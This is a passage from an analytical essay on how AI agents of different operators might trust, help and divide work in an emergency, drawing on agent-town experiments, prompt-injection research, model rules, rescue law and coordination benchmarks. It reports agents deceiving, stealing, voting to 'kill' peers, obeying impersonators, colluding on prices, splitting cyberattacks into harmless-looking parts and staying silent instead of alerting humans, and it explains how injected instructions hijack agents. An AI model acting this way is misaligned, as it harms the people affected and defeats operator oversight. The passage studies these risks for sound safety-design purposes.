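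False pleas were most common in the Claude town, where every agent ran on the same model and nobody committed a crime. An agent that trusted every distress call from a copy of itself would often have been wrong. But in the mixed town, the two Claude agents committed none of the twelve confirmed deceptions of any kind, while the Gemini agents committed ten.

Emergence AI's most publicised finding is that Claude agents, peaceful on their own, took up intimidation and theft in a town shared with other models' agents. However, Akkil and colleagues list only three violations by Claude agents in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. Grok agents changed more, and for the better. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. That may be right, but the Grok town lasted only about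 four days, and the lower rate is based on ten violations.

Akkil and colleagues also suggest that the mixed town may have developed some restraint, because crime there rose steeply and then levelled off. Emergence AI reports that this happened when seven of the agents died. Two Gemini agents had committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown (the company's summary gives a higher total), and one of them cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Crime may therefore have stopped mainly because fewer of the agents committing it were left.

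The published figures come from one run of each town. Emergence says it ran each version several times with broadly similar outcomes, and it used cheaper models rather than each developer's best. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. Verdict reports that it builds agent systems for businesses, and that its chief executive used the results to argue for adding a mathematically verified safety layer. Akkil and colleagues present the towns as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models.

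A follow-up in September 2026 came closer to an emergency. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days while the researchers introduced phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. According to the company, agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the agents. Barkley gives no figures on how often agents helped each other, so we can't tell whether the common threat led them to cooperate. A common predicament played little part in the other two experiments. Perrault and Wilder's models all owed upkeep, but no description distinguished a model facing the same danger, and Kundu and colleagues' similarity score did not take danger into account.

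### Robots that estimate who will help

Some engineers have designed machines whose decisions take into account the social identity of the people around them, rather than the machine's own. IDEA (Identity-Aware Architecture for Autonomous systems), from 2023 and 2024, starts from the finding that people tend to act on a group's expectations once they feel part of it. A rescue robot that can estimate whether a survivor feels part of a group can better predict whether that survivor will help someone else. IDEA then chooses the robot's action by looking for an equilibrium between the robot and the person, but this doesn't guarantee that help arrives within any time limit.

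Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues (2026), in *FormIDEAble*, add such a guarantee. One of the researchers is Mark Levine, who led the football-shirt experiment. In their example, a robot in a disaster zone finds a fallen person who can't move, and must either ask a nearby survivor to help or call a first responder, who may be needed elsewhere. The system takes in three kinds of information:

- the state of the scene, such as distances, available responders and urgency;
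- the probability that the survivor will agree, which a trained predictor estimates from cues such as what the person says;
- safety requirements, such as a maximum time before help arrives.

From these it builds a model of the possible sequences of events, with their durations, costs and probabilities. It then looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost among those that meet the safety requirement, P(the person gets help and cost ≤ *B*) ≥ *p*. The cost can be time or the use of scarce responders, *B* is the highest acceptable cost, and *p* is the minimum probability required.

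An invented example shows how the requirement can change a robot's choice. The robot can call a first responder, who always arrives in 6 minutes, or first ask a survivor to help. A survivor who agrees can help in 2 minutes, but a refusal delays the responder by a minute, so help takes 7. With a 70% chance of agreement, asking takes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 7 = 3.5 minutes on average. A robot that only minimised average time would therefore ask, and would do so whenever the chance of agreement was above 20%. But if the rule requires a 90% chance of help within 6 minutes, the robot must call the responder, because asking meets the limit only 70% of the time.

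The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the true chance of agreement is 50% but the predictor estimates 95%, the robot will ask, and will miss the limit half the time.

Lestingi and colleagues tested FormIDEAble in simulated evacuations of 150 to 700 people with 1 to 30 first responders. They compared it with IDEA, with having no robot, and with robots that always called staff or always asked survivors. Evacuation times differed from those with no robot by a small but statistically significant amount. The differences from IDEA and from always asking survivors were statistically significant but negligible, and the difference from always calling staff was not significant. FormIDEAble's ability to keep to a stated limit is therefore a stronger argument for it than its overall speed.

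Both systems are for machines working with people, and a version for machines working with each other would need different inputs. There is no evidence that an agent's tone or wording predicts whether it will help, though a survivor's may. The agent's record of answering similar requests and the limits its operator has set would probably be more informative. One agent's record could also help predict how others on the same model would behave, at least until an update changed them all at once.

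The probabilities would also have to account for copies of one model all agreeing or all refusing, since asking three of them may be no safer than asking one. The safety requirement in FormIDEAble comes from people planning for one machine. In the flood, the hospital and the courier would each have their own requirement, and a drone flight that satisfied the courier's battery limit could still miss the hospital's deadline.

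## Believing a stranger's request and being allowed to answer it

Suppose that at 01:40 the hospital's supply agent receives this message over one of the few working masts: "Person at 9 Mill Lane depends on an electric oxygen machine. Battery ends 04:00. Release one cylinder to the drone on your roof now." The household assistant sent the message and it is true, but the supply agent has never dealt with that assistant.

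A thief who wanted oxygen would send the same message. The sender writes unprompted, presses the agent to act quickly, and asks it to depart from its task of supplying the hospital's wards. People learn to distrust that combination in emails from strangers, and developers train agents to distrust it too.

### Why a plea resembles an attack

Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or another agent's message. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is reading as one sequence of text, and has to learn which parts to obey. An attacker might add a line to a delivery note telling the supply agent to mark every cylinder as released. If the agent obeyed such instructions, anyone who could get text in front of it would control the hospital's store. Developers therefore train models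 to follow instructions only from those entitled to give them.

Agents do not always act as they were trained to. In the two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues, some agents carried out requests from people who were not their owners. One accepted a stranger as its owner because the stranger had copied the owner's display name and opened a new channel.

Measured attack success rates depend heavily on the test. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that 23.6% of its test attacks on a browsing agent succeeded without extra protections and 11.2% with them. By November it reported about 1% for a newer model in a different test. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents succeeded, or about 3%. But an attacker can keep trying, and most agents were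 breached within 10 to 100 tries. In 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that OpenAI's model had become more resistant to direct injection, in which the attacker addresses the model itself.

An agent that refused every outside request would score perfectly on such tests and be useless in the flood, so the number of genuine requests it turns away matters as much, but few tests count them. *PIGuard* (2025), by Hao Li, Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues, tested filters that screen text for injections on 339 harmless samples containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". The accuracy of leading filters fell to around 60%, not far above guessing. These filters might also block genuine requests for oxygen, which often contain words like "now" and "release".

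*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) measured how many tasks an agent can still complete under a stricter defence. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools, so nothing in that material can change the plan. The system completed 77% of a set of office tasks, compared with 84% without the defence. That is a small loss on tasks a user has asked for, but the household assistant's request was in nobody's plan. A supply agent built this way could not act on it unless the hospital had planned for such messages.

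None of these tests included a genuine plea from another operator's agent, so how often current agents would turn one away is unknown.

### Who sent it, is it true, and may the agent act?

The supply agent has three things to find out, and an answer to one does not answer the others.

| Check | Question for the supply agent | Evidence it could use without the mobile network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Did this family's assistant send the message? | A digital signature that matches a key the hospital already holds |
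| Truth | Will someone at 9 Mill Lane run out of oxygen at 04:00? | The hospital's own patient records; a drone's view of dark windows in that street |
| Authority | May this agent release a cylinder to an outsider? | Instructions written beforehand; a member of staff in the building |

A digital signature lets the recipient check who signed a message. The sender's software combines the message with a secret number, the private key, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, since changing one character makes the check fail. The check needs no network, which is useful in a flood, but the hospital must already have the public key, or a certificate from somebody it trusts identifying the key's owner.

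A valid signature does not prove that a request for help is genuine. The message may be a recording from last month's drill, unless the signed text includes a time. Someone may have stolen the key. A prompt injection may also have tricked the assistant into sending a false request, which would still carry a valid signature.

Simon found the same gap in one of the 2026 incidents involving a single developer's agents. After some impersonation, about nineteen agents published keys and signed several hundred messages, though recipients did not always check the signatures. The group still organised itself around the false belief that a grader would inspect the transcripts of their work. Agents had read this in a document and repeated it to one another until they agreed, but nobody had tested it, so their agreement added no evidence. Simon adds that better authentication might even help a false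 belief spread, because it would carry a reliable name. He had seen people make a similar mistake during a kidnapping in Israel, when a WhatsApp rumour gained credibility because its wording suggested that it came from the military spokesperson.

Further reports of an emergency add evidence only if the agents sending them have checked for themselves. Suppose one in ten pleas for help is genuine, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a neighbour's agent is four times as likely to report a person in need when there is one as when there isn't. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Reports from three agents that each checked independently raise them to 64 to 9, or 88%. If the second and third agents are only passing on what the first told them, the probability stays at 31%, even if each of them signs the message. An agent that forwards a plea should therefore state whether it observed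 the need or was told about it.

Identity may be the easiest of the three checks for the supply agent to do without. If the hospital's records show a patient at 9 Mill Lane with an electric oxygen machine, and its own meters show that the power is out, the plea is plausible whoever sent it. Records and meter readings can't substitute for authority, because it has to come from the hospital.

### What operators and developers allow

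Operators usually limit an agent's task, its spending, and its access to data and tools. TechRepublic recommends giving agents only the access their tasks require, having ordinary software check every action against the user's permissions, and requiring human approval for payments, data exports and changes of access. This advice is sound on an ordinary day, but in the flood it stops two agents, including the household assistant, which has to export data to tell a stranger where a sick relative lives and what she depends on. European data-protection law allows the use of health data to protect the life of someone who can't consent, but a software permission that blocks the export has no such exception.

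The developer sets limits in addition to the operator's. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude takes instructions from its "principals", which are Anthropic, the operator and the user. Another operator's agent is not a principal, so Claude need not follow its instructions. Claude should be courteous to that agent as long as it is courteous in return, and may treat it with suspicion if it shows ill intent. Claude should treat instructions that appear in emails, documents or search results as information.

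An agent that treats a message as information does not have to obey the words "release one cylinder now", but it should still weigh the claim that a person's oxygen will run out at 04:00. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the wellbeing of people who are not its principals. Under the constitution, Claude should also refer users to emergency services or give them basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions. That rule is about users, and the relative at Mill Lane may count as a user of the household assistant but not of any agent at the hospital.

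The hospital's ban on outside releases has an obvious business reason, and Anthropic wants Claude to follow such restrictions even when the operator doesn't explain them. So a supply agent running on Claude, if it behaved as Anthropic intends, would probably keep the cylinder and try to pass the request to a person.

One of Anthropic's safeguards could fail in a flood. Claude should be wary of unverified text that claims to come from the operator if it would loosen Claude's limits, but can be less wary if it asks for more caution. A false request for caution usually does little harm. But a forged hospital notice to hold back all oxygen because of a contaminated batch would look like a request for caution and could kill someone.

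OpenAI's rules are similar in outline. Its *Model Spec* (2025) gives no authority by default to instructions in quoted text, files or tool output. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on controlling side effects, and adds explicit guidance on supporting human correction. In the flood, judgment and oversight may conflict, and the text alone won't show how a model would decide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to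 do in difficult cases. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits current models do not yet fully match the document.

A courier may also have good reason to land its drones as soon as the network fails, which is when the district needs them. From 12 November 2026, Anthropic requires operators of potentially dangerous autonomous equipment to be able to monitor and stop it, as Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports, and the equipment must remain safe if Claude disconnects. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* adds that the person supervising must be qualified. A courier that loses contact with its drones can no longer monitor or stop them.

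In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) note that emergencies involve "states of exception" that are uncommon in other settings, such as driving. They add that securing the data shared in disaster relief requires trust between agencies as well as encryption. They conclude that designers must specify how a system should adapt, and must consider social, legal and ethical rules from the start.

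### What the law asks of human strangers

Human strangers have faced the same problem for centuries, and maritime law has gone furthest in settling it. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, a ship's master who learns "from any source" that people are in distress must go to their aid at full speed if the ship can help. A master who cannot go, or who judges it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the ship's log. The treaty also forbids the ship's owner to prevent the master from making a decision needed to save life.

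These rules deal with each of the supply agent's checks. The master doesn't have to establish who is calling. The law handles lies mainly by punishing them afterwards. In the United States, knowingly sending a false distress call is a felony, and the caller must repay the cost of the search. The master also has the authority to act, whatever the owner prefers. An anonymous agent is hard to punish, so this solution depends on being able to trace a message to an operator.

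Autonomous ships raise the question of whether the duty still applies without a crew. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency responsible for SOLAS, planned to adopt a voluntary code for such ships in May 2026 and to bring a binding one into force in 2032. While drafting the voluntary code, member states agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene, so there is still a person who can bear the duty. A voluntary code also can't cancel a treaty obligation. A ship with nobody aboard may be unable to lift a swimmer out of the water, but it could still relay the call, stand by and light the scene.

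Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, also use shipping as a model for agents. They want agents to be identifiable, like ships that broadcast their position and ownership, and to have rules for avoiding conflict. Their comparison leaves out the duty to rescue, which is the part most needed in the flood.

On land, the law varies by country. In France, anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger, when they could do so or call for help without risk to themselves or others, faces up to five years in prison. Germany has a similar offence with a maximum of one year, and excuses people who could help only by neglecting other important duties. The hospital could plausibly use that excuse if its own wards were short of oxygen. English law and most American states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger, although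 parents, employers and people who caused the danger may have a duty to help.

Where people have no duty to help, the law can even discourage them from helping, because a rescuer who makes things worse may have to pay damages. American states therefore have "Good Samaritan" laws, which typically protect people who give unpaid help in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent. In 2008 the Supreme Court of California held that the state's law covered only medical care, so it did not protect a woman who had pulled a colleague from a crashed car. The legislature widened the law the following year. Legislators wrote these laws with individual rescuers in mind, so a courier whose drone dropped a cylinder through a windscreen could not count on the same protection.

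These duties fall on people, and the law does not treat an agent as a person. In France the offence requires someone to know of the danger and deliberately do nothing. If only the supply agent read the message, arguably no one at the hospital knew. A company that has an agent read its messages could therefore escape a duty that would have applied to the night clerk who used to read them.

### Loke's case for cooperating by default

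In *Designed to Cooperate*, Loke (2021) argues for building a duty of this kind into machines. Robots and vehicles of different owners that share public space should first try to cooperate, and consider alternatives only if there are problems. Most of his examples are modest, such as delivery robots from rival firms moving in single file through a narrow stretch of pavement or warning each other of hazards. But he also wants a robot to help another that has broken down.

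Loke's argument draws on Kant's test of asking whether everyone could follow the same rule, and on a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a rabbit, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both do best by cooperating, and he thinks many encounters between machines are like this.

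He derives two rules from Kant. One is to cooperate first, and the other is to ask "what would I want all of us to do?" The rules can give different answers. If the rabbit is worth more than a share of the stag, machines that cooperate first waste their time on the stag, while machines that ask the question hunt rabbits separately.

Loke admits that the other party may fail to cooperate, through a fault or malice. In the game, if the other hunter cooperates with probability *x*, going for the stag is better on average when *xp* + (1 − *x*)*r* > *q*, or *x* > (*q* − *r*)/(*p* − *r*). With payoffs of 10, 4 and 0, a hunter needs to be more than 40% sure of the other. If a false partner can also rob the hunter, so that *r* is −20, the figure rises to 80%.

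*Exploitation.* Attackers are also a worse problem than faulty sensors, because they adapt and send more false requests when earlier ones succeed. If it became known that hospital agents release oxygen on request, false requests would increase, and a calculation based on last year's share of genuine pleas would be out of date. Loke's second rule handles this better than his first, because under it an agent considers what every hospital's agent should do with an unverified plea. A sensible agent would not choose "always release", because that would empty the stores.

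Loke also concedes that the requirements of a machine's stakeholders may conflict with cooperation, and that cooperating can be ethical but burdensome. The courier's customers paid for deliveries, and the hospital plans for its own patients first. Operators could still accept cooperation as a default if it bound their competitors equally, which supports Loke's proposal that robots be certified as cooperative before they may use public space. However, he doubts that tests could cover every situation, and a flood with four unconnected agents is the sort that testers would miss.

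Agents that readily cooperate with each other may also collude against everyone else. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. If the couriers' agents agreed on who serves which streets, the agreement would be sensible during a flood but would illegally divide the market the next day. Limits on each agent don't fully prevent collusion. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz point out that agents that passed their safety tests have carried out cyberattacks by dividing the work into innocent-looking pieces. The agents in Simon's larger incident also cooperated impressively on a break-in.

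The risk of collusion is a reason to limit the scope and duration of cooperation, as governments have done for competing companies. In March 2020 the British government relaxed competition law so that supermarkets could share depots, delivery vans and information on stock levels during the pandemic. The companies could cooperate on supply for a limited period but were not permitted to discuss prices. Loke suggests that robots could download "cooperation rules" from a city's own platform, which would allow a similar arrangement for machines.

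### Permission in advance and a person within reach

Before an emergency, an operator could give its agent a narrow standing permission that takes effect only under stated conditions. Suppose the hospital has 40 oxygen cylinders and its wards need at most 30 by morning. The hospital could let the supply agent release up to five cylinders while the mains power is off, with no more than one going to each address. The agent could send them only to addresses in the hospital's own records of patients who use oxygen at home, and it would have to log each release.

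This arrangement answers most of the objections. The hospital's own meters trigger the permission, so an attacker can't trigger it by sending a message. The hospital can lose at most five cylinders, a limit it chose. A liar gains little, since the oxygen goes to a patient's home rather than to whoever asked. The agent also has less to verify, because it checks a known address instead of a stranger's honesty. The permission to release oxygen doesn't let the agent discuss anything else with the courier.

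The supply agent must trust the drone agent as well as the household assistant, because the drone could take the cylinder elsewhere. A signature from a courier the hospital already knows, with a camera record of the delivery, would reduce that risk without removing it.

If the hospital accepted any address, the limit would let an attacker crowd out a true plea by sending 100 false ones. With five cylinders released at random among the 101 pleas, the relative would have about a 5% chance of getting one. Checking the address prevents this but excludes anyone whose oxygen came from a different hospital. The permission also doesn't cover a neighbour who needs insulin. Anthropic's constitution describes the general trade-off that firm rules make manipulation harder but fail in situations nobody foresaw.

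Unforeseen cases have to go to a human, and the flood has cut off the usual one. Even when the connection works, requests to remote staff can back up if many machines send them at once, as happened with Waymo's cars. The hospital does better if someone in the building has the authority to decide. The pharmacist may be unreachable, but a night nurse two floors up could approve a release if the hospital had given her that power. SOLAS similarly leaves the decision with the ship's master rather than the owner's office.

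Referral also depends on the agent choosing to alert a person. In Simon's larger incident, which involved about 1,200 agents, only a handful considered doing so and none did. Those agents were breaking rules and had reason to keep quiet. A supply agent that is only unsure what to do might be more likely to alert someone, but an operator should test this before relying on it.

An agent often has more time to refer a request than the message suggests. The plea arrived at 01:40 and the battery lasts until 04:00. If loading and flying take 30 minutes, the supply agent can wait until 03:30, which leaves it 110 minutes to reach the nurse, look up the address and ask the drone agent for a view of the street. Working out the latest safe time to decide also makes it harder for an attacker to use their main tool, which is demanding an immediate answer.

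If nobody has answered by 03:30, an agent with standing permission to release the cylinder can do so. An agent without that permission should refuse. It should have warned the household assistant at 01:40 that it would probably refuse, so that the assistant could spend the next two hours asking elsewhere. It should also record its reason for refusing, as a ship's master must, so that someone at the hospital can read it in the morning.

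## Dividing the work without a shared plan

Agents that believe a request, have permission to answer it and are willing to do so can still leave people without help if several go to the same place. Suppose people on four roofs need medicine, and four couriers each have one drone agent with enough charge for one trip. If the agents can't communicate and each picks a roof at random, each roof has a (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, chance of getting no drone. On average, 1.3 of the four roofs get nothing. The chance that every roof gets exactly one drone is 4!/4⁴, or about 9%.

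Adding more agents doesn't help if the number of roofs grows equally. When *n* agents each independently choose one of *n* roofs at random, the chance that no agent chooses a given roof is (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which rises towards 1/*e*, or about 37%, as *n* grows.

An ordering rule removes the gap without requiring the agents to send messages during the flood. The agents sort themselves by some fixed number, such as the courier's licence number, and sort the roofs from north to south. The agent with the lowest number takes the northernmost roof, the next agent takes the next roof, and so on.

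The rule works only if every agent has the same two lists. Suppose courier D's agent doesn't know that courier A is in the district. It counts itself third instead of fourth and sends its drone to the third roof, where it meets C's drone, while the fourth roof gets nothing. An agent that has heard of a fifth roof further north makes a similar mistake, because its whole list of roofs shifts by one place.

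Operators could avoid the roll call by giving each courier a fixed zone beforehand. Then D's agent goes to its own roof whether or not A is flying. But if A is out of action, A's zone gets nothing, however badly people there need help. With an ordering rule, the agents could instead sort the roofs by urgency, so that when they know a courier is missing, the least urgent roof goes without a delivery.

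### Choices that stand out

Without a rule, people sometimes coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling described this in 1960, after asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on either. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, at noon. Such a choice, called a focal point, doesn't have to be better than the alternatives, as long as each person expects the other to notice it too.

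*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier studies had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered several answers, and players succeeded if they chose the same one. In the main comparison, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people drew on shared culture. The models tended to choose structurally central options. Asking them for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above.

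More reasoning did not help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then often picked the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models from different families did. Aharon and colleagues also point out that if two players find different things salient, they may have no focal point.

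They then gave models a map and a starting point and asked them to predict where searchers had found each of 65 missing hikers. Prompting a model to choose a spot that would stand out to a person brought its guesses only 11 metres closer on average. The prompt helped more when the hiker had been found near a landmark or trail junction, cutting the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But the researchers identified those cases from the hikers' true locations, which a search team would not know.

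Focal points have a more basic drawback for dividing work, which is that they bring agents together when the four drones need to separate. If the hospital stands out on everyone's map, all four may fly there. The agents need a focal rule for dividing the work, but more than one rule may be focal, as when three couriers' agents each expected a different drone to fly to the water company.

Copies tend to choose alike, which is a particular problem here. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this the symmetry trap, and it arises when copies act at the same moment without exchanging messages. A public label, such as "agent 2", identifies each copy but does not tell it what to do. Randomness in their answers separates the copies only by chance, as with the four roofs. *Theory of Scene* proposes that each copy work out the same division of the whole job from the scene they share, then use its label to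 find its own part.

### Agents that meet for the first time

Researchers study cooperation between agents built by different designers under two names, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination. Peter Stone and colleagues set out the problem of ad hoc teamwork in 2010. The goal is to build an agent that can work well with teammates it has never met, on a task that all of them can contribute to, when the designer controls only that one agent. In zero-shot coordination, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, several designers train their agents separately, and the agents must succeed at their first meeting. The designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on what to do in a particular task.

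Zero-shot coordination is closer to what rival couriers could arrange. They might adopt common principles for their agents, but they can't rehearse every flood.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on small games of this kind. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob must guess which. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side without losing points, or leave it off. She can also remove the wall, which shows Bob the animal but loses the pair 5 points. They gain 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrong. Either player can end the game for a small reward.

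If the players have agreed that "light on" means "cat", they score 10 every time. But "light on" could just as well mean "dog", so players without an agreement should remove the wall and take a guaranteed 5.

The researchers asked models from five developers to write programs that could play both parts, and told them that the partner's program would come from elsewhere. They then paired the programs in different ways. The last column of the table gives results after the researchers gave every model the same written rule against relying on arbitrary signals or interchangeable roles.

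| Game | Program with itself | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models | Different models, shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ten rounds of a similar game | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 | −16.0 |
| Fragile bridge | −185 | −86 | −147 | −93 |

In the first game, 51% of the pairings between different models' programs failed (scored zero or less). The programs ordered the words in sensible but different ways. Some paired "cat" with "on" because they placed both first in their lists, while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean "cat". Using the same model did not guarantee success either, since pairs of programs that Claude Opus 4.5 had written separately averaged −7.5.

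The shared rule cut failures between different models to 1%, because nearly all the programs now removed the wall. It did much less in most other games, and the apparent gains in the tunnel and on the bridge are small compared with the variation between runs.

The tunnel and bridge games come closest to dividing work, because one player has to go first. Hayler and colleagues modelled the tunnel on a video of two Waymo cars that each kept yielding to the other at a narrow passage. The bridge collapses if both players stay on it for more than one turn, with a penalty of 1,000 points. When Grok 4.1 Fast played both parts move by move, it failed in 14% of games. The shared rule stopped the collapses, but failures rose to 30% because each player waited for the other to step on.

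That result shows a problem with general principles. A rule against arbitrary roles prevents reckless guesses about what a partner will do, but it also prevents equal agents from dividing work, because they can only do so with an arbitrary rule such as "the lower number goes first". Operators therefore need to agree on a particular convention for dividing work.

Better models may still need a shared plan. In the cat-or-dog game, Claude Opus 5 never took the safe option of removing the wall at low reasoning effort, but took it in 74% of trials at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol took it in only 11% even at high effort, while the older GPT-5.2 took it in about 75%. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and relied instead on the light, without a consistent code for it.

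Agents that can talk avoid some of these failures but run into others. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on a task in which two agents saw the same maze, with different squares hidden from each, and had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone, even when the lone agent had to combine the same two partial maps.

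In one failure, an agent wrote positions as row and column while its copy read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) were the same either way, so neither agent noticed. Drone agents could make the same mistake if one counts roofs from the north and another from the river.

OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini got 77% of the way to the goal on average when o3 opened the conversation, compared with 62% when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it usually began by defining the coordinates and listing what it needed to know, but when GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 tended to copy its looser style. In a flood, the agent with the best signal may write first even if another agent has a better plan.

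### Announce, bid, award, report

A procedure for dividing work can be simple enough for very different agents to follow. Reid Smith designed the contract net, published in 1980, for computers working together on one problem. An agent with a job announces it, other agents bid, and the announcer awards it to one bidder, who reports back.

Suppose the hospital's supply agent has permission to release the oxygen cylinder for 9 Mill Lane and can reach three couriers' drone agents by radio.

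| Step | What happens | If the message is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Announce, 02:00 | The supply agent describes the job: one 4 kg cylinder, from the hospital roof to Mill Lane, by 04:00. Bids must give an arrival time and the charge left afterwards, and close at 02:05. | Fewer agents bid |
| Bid, by 02:05 | Courier A offers 02:50 with 40% charge left. B offers 02:35 with 5% left. C's drones can't lift 4 kg, so C doesn't bid. | The supply agent may miss the best offer |
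| Award, 02:06 | The supply agent chooses A, because a headwind could bring B's drone down. | A's drone stays put while the supply agent expects it |
| Report, 02:50 | A's agent reports the delivery and sends a photograph. | The supply agent may send a second cylinder |

The agents need only a common message format and a little time to divide the work, not a shared model, map or set of priorities. Each role lasts for one job, so the drone agent can bid to carry oxygen and, a minute later, announce that it needs somewhere to recharge.

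Assigning jobs one at a time can give poor results. Suppose A could reach Mill Lane in 10 minutes and a clinic in 12, while B would need 11 minutes for Mill Lane and 40 for the clinic. If the supply agent announces Mill Lane first, A wins it and the clinic waits 40 minutes for B. Sending A to the clinic and B to Mill Lane would serve both within 12 minutes. If the supply agent already knows about both jobs, it can find this better assignment by announcing them together.

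Smith's computers also had no reason to misstate a bid, but a courier's agent might overstate its flight time so that a rival gets the job.

If the supply agent, which announced the job, loses power at 02:05 before awarding it, A and B will both have set charge aside for a job that nobody will award. An expiry time on each bid would free them for other work, but the cylinder would still be on the hospital roof. If the supply agent fails after awarding the job, A's drone can still finish the delivery. But if the drone crashes on the way, nobody will be left to notice the missing report and announce the job again.

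The tower's building agent could act as a standby and take over if it receives nothing from the supply agent for ten minutes. But the supply agent may be working normally and have lost only its link to the tower. Both agents would then award the job, and two drones would set out for the same cylinder.

Computer networks often prevent rival leaders by requiring a leader to have votes from more than half the group. In a group of five where each agent votes once, two agents can't both get three votes. But the agents have to know that there are five of them, and if the flood splits them into groups of two, two and one, no group can elect a leader.

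The couriers could instead broadcast their bids to one another and all apply the same award rule, for example "the earliest arrival with at least 15% charge left". No single failure would then stop the process. But this is another ordering rule and has the same weakness. If A doesn't hear a better bid from another courier, both drones fly.

### Simulated wildfires

*CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) uses a simulated wildfire to test whether language-model agents can divide emergency work on a larger scale. Firefighters cut trees, spray water and rescue civilians. Bulldozers clear vegetation faster than firefighters can, drones scout, and helicopters carry people and water. Each agent sees only part of the map, and the fire spreads according to wind, slope, vegetation and moisture. The 12 levels range from cutting marked trees to a full emergency with 15 agents.

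The researchers tested four existing systems for organising agents, all running on GPT-4o. CAMON has a leader, but the role passes between agents. HMAS-2 has a central planner that revises its plan after feedback. COELA and Embodied have no leader.

| Task | Best possible | CAMON | HMAS-2 | COELA | Embodied | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 18 marked trees (3 agents) | 18 | 18 | 17.4 | 14 | 14.6 | 0 |
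| Cut 75 marked trees (10 agents) | 75 | 72 | 56.3 | 57.7 | 50.3 | 0 |
| Fly 12 firefighters to a site | 12 | 10 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Rescue 9 civilians, location known | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Find and rescue 5 civilians | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put out a fire with water | 0 | −593 | −624 | −635 | −636 | −520 |
| Full emergency | 0 | −5,572 | −5,523 | −5,516 | −5,539 | −5,503 |

The teams could divide up a list of trees, but none of them rescued anyone they first had to locate. In the fire tasks, each destroyed tree lowered the score by one point and each lost agent lowered it by 20. Sending firefighters to put out the fire produced a lower average score than leaving them idle. The difference was about equal to the penalty for losing four to six of the eight firefighters. In the full emergency, scores varied so much between runs that the systems' results were indistinguishable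 from those of doing nothing.

Agents often duplicated work, with or without a leader. In the leaderless systems, several agents cut the same tree because none had an overall view, and some teams made little progress as each agent proposed a plan for everybody. Leaders also sent several agents to one tree when dividing a larger job, such as clearing a firebreak.

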